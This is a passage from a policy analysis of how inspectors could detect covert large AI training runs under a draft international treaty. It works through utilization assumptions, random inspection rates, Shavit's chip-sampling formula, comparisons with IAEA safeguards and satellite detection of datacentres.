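*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends that inspectors often arrive at short notice and at random times, which makes cover-ups harder. If random visits to a site are m days apart on average, the chance of at least one visit within D days is 1 − e^(−D/m). For a 90 percent chance, m must be D/2.3.

The table applies this to the reference case. It assumes that any visit during the run would detect it, and that confirming the violation and responding would together take 30 days. Thirty days could easily be too few, because the draft treaty sets no deadline for deciding to inspect.

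| Assumed utilization | Length of the run | Days left for detection | Average days between visits | Visits per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 59 days | 29 | 12 | 29 |
| 55% | 106 days | 76 | 33 | 11 |
| 40% | 146 days | 116 | 51 | 7 |
| 20% | 293 days | 263 | 114 | 3 |

Assuming 100 percent utilization instead of 20 percent cuts the estimated length of the run to a fifth but requires nine times as many visits, because 30 days must be left for confirmation and response in either case. With hundreds of sites to visit, the difference in cost would be large.

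Assuming low utilization to save money is risky, though. If inspectors planned for 20 percent utilization and the violator reached 55 percent, their chance of visiting in time would be 49 percent instead of 90 percent. If they planned for 40 percent utilization, that chance would be 78 percent.

### Four possible figures

The most cautious choice is the physical limit. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) explain the reasoning for the related problem of how much hidden computation a power meter outside the chips would fail to rule out. The meter can't show how much energy each operation takes, so they measured the possible range on A100s and used the values that would help a cheater most. Their upper bound on hidden work was 1.16 times what the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format. They call this "the safe direction" for a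 security claim because the bound never understates the hidden work.

A bound of this kind can be far from what anyone could do in practice, because a cheater may not be able to achieve all the favourable values at once. The best schedule that Kimpson and colleagues demonstrated hid 0.41 times the machine's capacity, about a third of the bound. Assuming 100 percent utilization has the same weakness, because an H100 under sustained load can't exceed about 74 percent of its 16-bit peak. At that limit, the reference case would take at least 79 days in 16-bit format.

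The physical limit also depends on the number format. An A100's peak is twice as high in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so the bound on hidden work can exceed the machine's declared capacity. On H100s at their full 8-bit peak, the reference case would take 29 days. A 30-day response would then be too late even if verifiers discovered the run on its first day, so a verifier who assumed the absolute limit would have to conclude that no inspection schedule could work.

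The draft treaty comes close to this choice. It assumes half of the 8-bit peak, which equals the full 16-bit peak, so its method gives 59 days for the reference case. Scher and colleagues do not use utilization to decide which clusters to register. They set the limit at the combined peak of 16 H100s, 15,824 trillion FLOP/s, and an inspector can calculate a cluster's peak from the type and number of its chips. But setting a response deadline requires an assumption about how fast the chips will train.

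A second option is the best published utilization, about 55 percent, which gives 106 days. Engineers have reached this on more than 12,000 chips, so a verifier can't dismiss it as theoretical. Developers may be able to exceed it, or may already have done so without reporting it. Dense models trained mainly in 8-bit arithmetic might reach the equivalent of 65 percent of the 16-bit peak, which would shorten the run to 90 days. But utilization tends to fall as clusters grow, and nobody has published a result of 55 percent on 100,000 chips.

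A third option is to use a low percentile of the combined estimate. If the verifier knows the stock and the size of the run, the ranges used earlier for utilization, failures and learning efficiency give a 90 percent range of about 160 to 580 days. Planning for the 5th percentile would mean assuming a run takes 160 days, and only one run in twenty would finish sooner. This method makes the accepted risk explicit, and a government could choose a lower percentile if it thought the danger was greater.

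An excellent team at a single site could finish in 110 days, well before the 5th percentile. The calculation treats the violator's skill as a matter of chance, but a government that risks breaking a treaty will probably assign its best engineers. Percentiles are therefore a poor way to predict a determined violator's skill, though they work well for expressing uncertainty about the stock of chips.

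The last option is a central estimate of 223 days, with failures included. It is useful for budgeting because it indicates how long surveillance of a suspected site might have to continue. It is a bad basis for a deadline because about half of all runs would finish earlier, and a response planned for day 223 would come almost four months after the excellent team finished.

The best published performance, with a margin for 8-bit arithmetic, is the easiest of these assumptions to defend. It is based on results that engineers have achieved, and it still leaves some time for detection. The resulting figure is 65 percent of the 16-bit peak, and at that rate the reference case takes 90 days.

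### When a low figure is the cautious one

Suppose inspectors find that a site with 100,000 H100s has been training one model for 120 days. They want to know whether the owner has already finished a model the size of the reference case. At 55 percent utilization, the run would have ended two weeks earlier, but at 40 percent it would need almost another month.

The right utilization figure depends on what inspectors want to claim. They should assume high utilization before saying that no finished model exists, because they would have to show that even an excellent team could not have completed one. Accusing the owner of having a finished model requires showing that even a mediocre team would have completed one, which calls for a low figure such as 20 percent. At 20 percent, the run takes 293 days. The evidence supports neither claim after 120 days, because an excellent team could have finished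 by then but a mediocre one would not have.

Inspectors could much more easily prove the lesser accusation that the owner had exceeded the draft treaty's limit of 1e24 FLOP. Even at 20 percent utilization, the site would have passed that limit in 14 hours, so inspectors would not need to know how far training had progressed.

False alarms are another reason to consider lower figures. If a credible tip arrives on day 60 of a suspected run and an effective response takes 30 days, a government that assumes 55 percent utilization has 16 days to check the tip before it must act. At 40 percent it has 56 days, and at 20 percent more than 200. If the response is a request for an inspection, acting on weak evidence does little harm, and the short deadline is reasonable. If the response is a military strike, a mistake could start a war, so the government might accept some risk of being late to get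 more time to check.

Automatic monitoring would make such decisions frequent. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* describes a power-meter test set to raise a false alarm in one of every thousand day-long observations. At that rate, inspectors monitoring 1,000 innocent sites would get about one false alarm a day. The researchers used simulated power data, and they warn that other programs with a similar rhythm can also trigger the detector. Repeating the measurement would not clear an innocent site that ran such a program every day, so inspectors would need time for a different kind of check.

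A government can use both kinds of figure at once. It can use a high utilization figure to decide when to take minor steps, such as questions and inspections, and require stronger evidence before any step that would be hard to undo.

### Shavit's inspection formula

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, had to make the same choice when calculating how many chips inspectors should examine. In the proposed scheme, each chip's built-in software would, at random moments, save a fingerprint of the model weights then in its memory. Owners would keep records of their training runs, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips to check that every fingerprint matched a permitted run. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) also concludes that inspections would probably need chips with activity logs to detect unauthorized training.

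The number of chips to examine in each monitoring period is:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)] × (Tm / T)

q = [H / (a × T × N)] × (1 − e^(−f × Tm))

- s is the number of chips that inspectors examine in each period.
- p is the probability of detection they want, such as 0.9.
- Tm is the length of a monitoring period in days, and T is the length of the run.
- H is the size of run to be caught, in FLOP.
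- a is the number of FLOP a chip can perform in a day.
- N is the number of chips the owner has (Shavit writes C).
- f is the average number of fingerprints a chip saves per day.
- q is the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence of the run.

The first part of q is the share of the owner's chips that took part. Completing H operations in T days requires at least H/(a × T) chips, and dividing by N gives this share. The second part is the chance that a participating chip saved at least one fingerprint during the period. If inspectors examine s chips, the chance that none holds evidence is (1 − q)^s. If a run lasts for several periods, inspectors sample T/Tm times, so the chance that they miss it every time is (1 − q)^(s × T/Tm). Setting this equal to 1 − p and solving for s gives the formula.

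Shavit sets a to the chip's full peak speed and calls this conservative. The faster each chip runs, the fewer chips are needed to finish the same run in the same time, and the less likely a random sample is to include one of them. Assuming 100 percent utilization therefore errs on the safe side here too, though the risk is that too few chips hold evidence, not that the run ends too soon.

The guarantee applies only to runs of at least 2H. Only fingerprints from the second H operations are incriminating, because the owner could have stopped at the limit after the first H. The formula also guarantees detection only within Tm days after the run ends, which is too late for a detection window. Shavit suggests that inspectors who want to catch a run before it reaches H can set their target at a fraction of H and sample continuously.

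An owner gains little by using fewer chips for longer. Each chip is less likely to have taken part, but inspectors have more opportunities to sample. In one of Shavit's examples, inspectors have a 90 percent chance of catching a run that uses 20 percent of the owner's chips. Using a hundredth as many chips for a hundred times as long would lower that chance only to about 87 percent. Using more chips for less time doesn't help either, because more of them could then hold evidence.

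### One row of the table, recalculated

One row of Shavit's table covers a projected run of 9.9e24 FLOP by an owner with 100,000 H100s. The table rounds the H100's peak to 1,000 trillion FLOP/s, so a chip performs 8.64e19 FLOP per day. The run takes 30 days, each chip saves a fingerprint every ten days on average, and inspectors want a 90 percent chance of detection. With monitoring periods that also last 30 days:

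- Chips needed: 9.9e24 / (8.64e19 × 30) = about 3,820, or 3.8 percent of the stock.
- Chance that a participating chip holds a fingerprint: 1 − e^(−3) = 95 percent.
- Chance that a sampled chip holds evidence: 0.038 × 0.95 = 3.6 percent.
- Chips to sample: log(0.1) / log(1 − 0.036) = about 62 per period, or 758 per year.

The table itself gives 771 per year, probably because it uses an approximation that works when the share of participating chips is small.

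At 40 percent utilization, the owner would need about 9,550 chips to finish in 30 days. A sampled chip would have a 9.1 percent chance of holding evidence, so inspectors would need only 24 samples per period, or 295 per year, which would cut their work by more than 60 percent. But if they sampled at that lower rate and the violator ran at full speed, the chance of detection would fall from 90 to 59 percent.

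Shavit assumes chips run at their full 16-bit peak, which is not the worst case. At the full 8-bit peak, half as many chips could finish the run in the same time, and inspectors would need about 1,530 samples per year. No training run has come near that speed, so Shavit's figure already includes a comfortable margin.

The same method can be used to test whether inspectors would catch the reference case in time if its 100,000 chips were declared and were among the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, all with working logs. The run would pass the draft treaty's limit within hours, so nearly every fingerprint would be incriminating and the problem with the first H operations would disappear. To have a 90 percent chance of finding the run within 30 days of its start, inspectors would have to sample about 490 chips worldwide every 30 days. Confirmation and response would take another 30 days,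 for a total of 60. At full 16-bit speed, the run would already have ended on day 59, but at 65 percent utilization it would have a month left of its 90 days.

The calculation covers only chips that inspectors know about and that carry the logging software. A hidden stock would consist of chips outside this group. Shavit notes that hundreds of thousands of chips had already been sold by 2023, and that governments might be unable to add the necessary security features to many of them, or even to find them.

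### What nuclear inspectors do

Shavit estimates that catching runs of 1e25 FLOP anywhere in the world would take about 232 inspectors, assuming 10 million chips that are each three times as fast as an H100. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, had 280 inspectors in 2021. Like chip inspectors, it has to discover violations before they are complete.

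The agency's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines conversion time as the time needed to turn nuclear material into the metal components of a bomb. Estimates of this time depend on the material's starting form.

| Starting material | Conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days |
| Pure compounds, unirradiated mixtures and scrap | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months |
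| Low-enriched uranium or thorium | 3 to 12 months |

These estimates assume a violator that already has all the necessary plants, has tested the processes with substitute materials, and has finished the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. The IAEA also leaves out the time needed to transport the material and assemble the weapon. Its standard inspection rules are based on the premise that any country might have the necessary capabilities, whatever else is known about it.

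The IAEA uses detection time to decide how often to inspect. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, detection time should roughly match conversion time, though a longer detection time may be acceptable in a country where the agency has concluded that there is no undeclared material.

This practice would favour a high utilization figure for AI training. The verifier would assume that the violator had already finished its experiments, tested its software and learned to recover quickly from failures. It could assume a lower figure for countries with a long record of openness. The practice also supports using the best demonstrated performance instead of the physical limit, since conversion times describe a well-prepared industrial process, not the fastest one physics allows.

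But the comparison fails because training time depends on the number of chips, which is the largest uncertainty for a hidden stock. Conversion time depends on the form of the material, which inspectors usually know from a country's declarations. No single table of training times could cover both 10,000 hidden chips and 500,000.

The amount of material needed for a bomb also changes far less than the computation needed for a given AI capability. The agency plans around 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, the approximate amounts from which it can't rule out someone making a bomb. The computation needed may fall threefold in a year, so a detection window that is short enough today could soon be too long.

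Inspectors can detect diverted plutonium by measuring what remains. But training uses up no chips, so a declared site has the same number before and after an illegal run. Counting is enough to detect missing chips, but not forbidden work on chips that are still there, which is why Shavit's scheme needs logs.

Allowing detection to take as long as conversion also leaves no time to respond before the components are ready. The agency has accepted even longer delays in practice. Its traditional goal was to detect a diversion of unirradiated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month, although the metal could become bomb components in 7 to 10 days. Such a goal can still deter a country that fears being caught. It would be much less effective against a violator who expected the finished model to outweigh any punishment, so the detection window for AI training has to be the length of the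 run minus the time needed to respond.

### How small a site can inspectors find?

The time needed to detect a hidden site depends largely on its size. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that satellites can reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Smaller sites are much harder to detect. The main clue is cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 chips needs cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual on a building of only 2,000 square metres. At 1,000 chips, the equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

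A program by Joshua Clymer searches satellite images for data centers. In his sample, it found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Electricity records are less conclusive even for larger sites, because a steady 10-megawatt load could also belong to a cryptocurrency mine or a factory.

The table compares detectability with the time each site would need at 55 percent utilization, assuming no other losses and no deliberate concealment.

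| Chips at the site | Detection by satellite | 1e24 FLOP | 2.1e25 FLOP | 5e26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Reliable | 5 hours | 4.5 days | 106 days |
| 10,000 | Mostly reliable | 2 days | 45 days | 2.9 years |
| 1,000 | Difficult | 21 days | 447 days | 29 years |
| 100 | Very unlikely | 213 days | 12 years | 291 years |

A single site too small for satellites to recognize is also too slow for the reference case. It could still break the draft treaty's limit, since 1,000 chips would need only three weeks to reach 1e24 FLOP. Satellites therefore protect much better against a very large run than against a small violation.

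A large site is less certain to be found if its owner actively hides it. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, no one can then rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though concealing 100,000 would be difficult. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Concealment can slow a run, but a detection window shouldn't assume this, because an owner who believes the site is unknown may not disguise the work inside it.

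A violator could also join ten sites of 10,000 chips with fast fibre and lose little speed, while each site would be as hard to find as any other 10,000-chip site. The verifier should therefore use the total hidden stock to calculate the length of the run, and the size of each site to calculate the chance of detection. Baker and colleagues expect that whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip could still expose a project split across sites, because neither depends on recognizing a large building.

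Records of chip sales also help limit how many chips could be hidden. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that careful tracing would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, and treats this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. *Introducing Plan A* reports a more optimistic estimate by the AI Futures Project, that the United States and China together could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. The remaining 1.5 percent of today's 20.2 million frontier chips would be about 300,000. If each chip is treated as an H100 at 55 percent utilization, 300,000 would finish the reference case in 35 days and a million in 11.

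### Setting and revising the window

A verifier can calculate the time available for detection as:

detection time = k × C / (N × P × U) − R

C, N, P and U mean the same as in the duration formula, and R is the time needed to confirm a violation and respond. The factor k is the share of the run after which a saved copy of the model would be too dangerous, so k is 1 if only the finished model would be. The calculation leaves out failures and learning losses because a well-prepared violator could keep both small.

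For the reference case, the steps are:

1. Choose the run to be stopped and the largest hidden stock that the evidence can't rule out. Here these are 5e26 FLOP and 100,000 H100s.
2. Assume 65 percent of the 16-bit peak. The shortest plausible run is then 90 days.
3. Choose k. At 0.8, the response has to take effect by day 72.
4. Subtract the 30 days for confirmation and response. This leaves 42 days for detection.
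5. Set the monitoring to match. For a 90 percent chance of a visit within 42 days, random inspections should be about 18 days apart on average.

The choice of k is a judgment about the model, and it strongly affects how much time is left for detection. If a half-trained model would already be dangerous, the response has to take effect by day 45, which leaves only 15 days for detection.

The verifier should repeat the calculation whenever an input changes. If inspectors found and removed 40,000 of the 100,000 hidden chips, the shortest run would grow to 150 days and the time for detection would grow from 42 to 90 days. If a developer published a result of 75 percent utilization on a large cluster, the time for detection would shrink from 42 to 32 days.

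Better algorithms would shorten the window even without such news. The draft treaty already requires parties to update their chip registers at least every 90 days, which would be a natural time to recalculate the window. If the aim is to prevent a particular capability and the computation it requires falls threefold each year, the time for detection would drop from 42 days to 25 after the first 90 days, and to zero after nine and a half months. If a treaty slowed software progress to 50 percent a year, the time for detection would reach zero after about 26 months. Better algorithms wouldn't shorten a window that protects a fixed legal threshold.

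When the result is negative, more frequent inspections can't help. The reference case would take 18 days on 500,000 hidden chips at 65 percent utilization, so with k at 0.8 the response would have to take effect by day 14. A 30-day response would be too late even if inspectors detected the run on its first day. If governments agreed on the response in advance and cut R to six days, they would have about eight days to detect the run.
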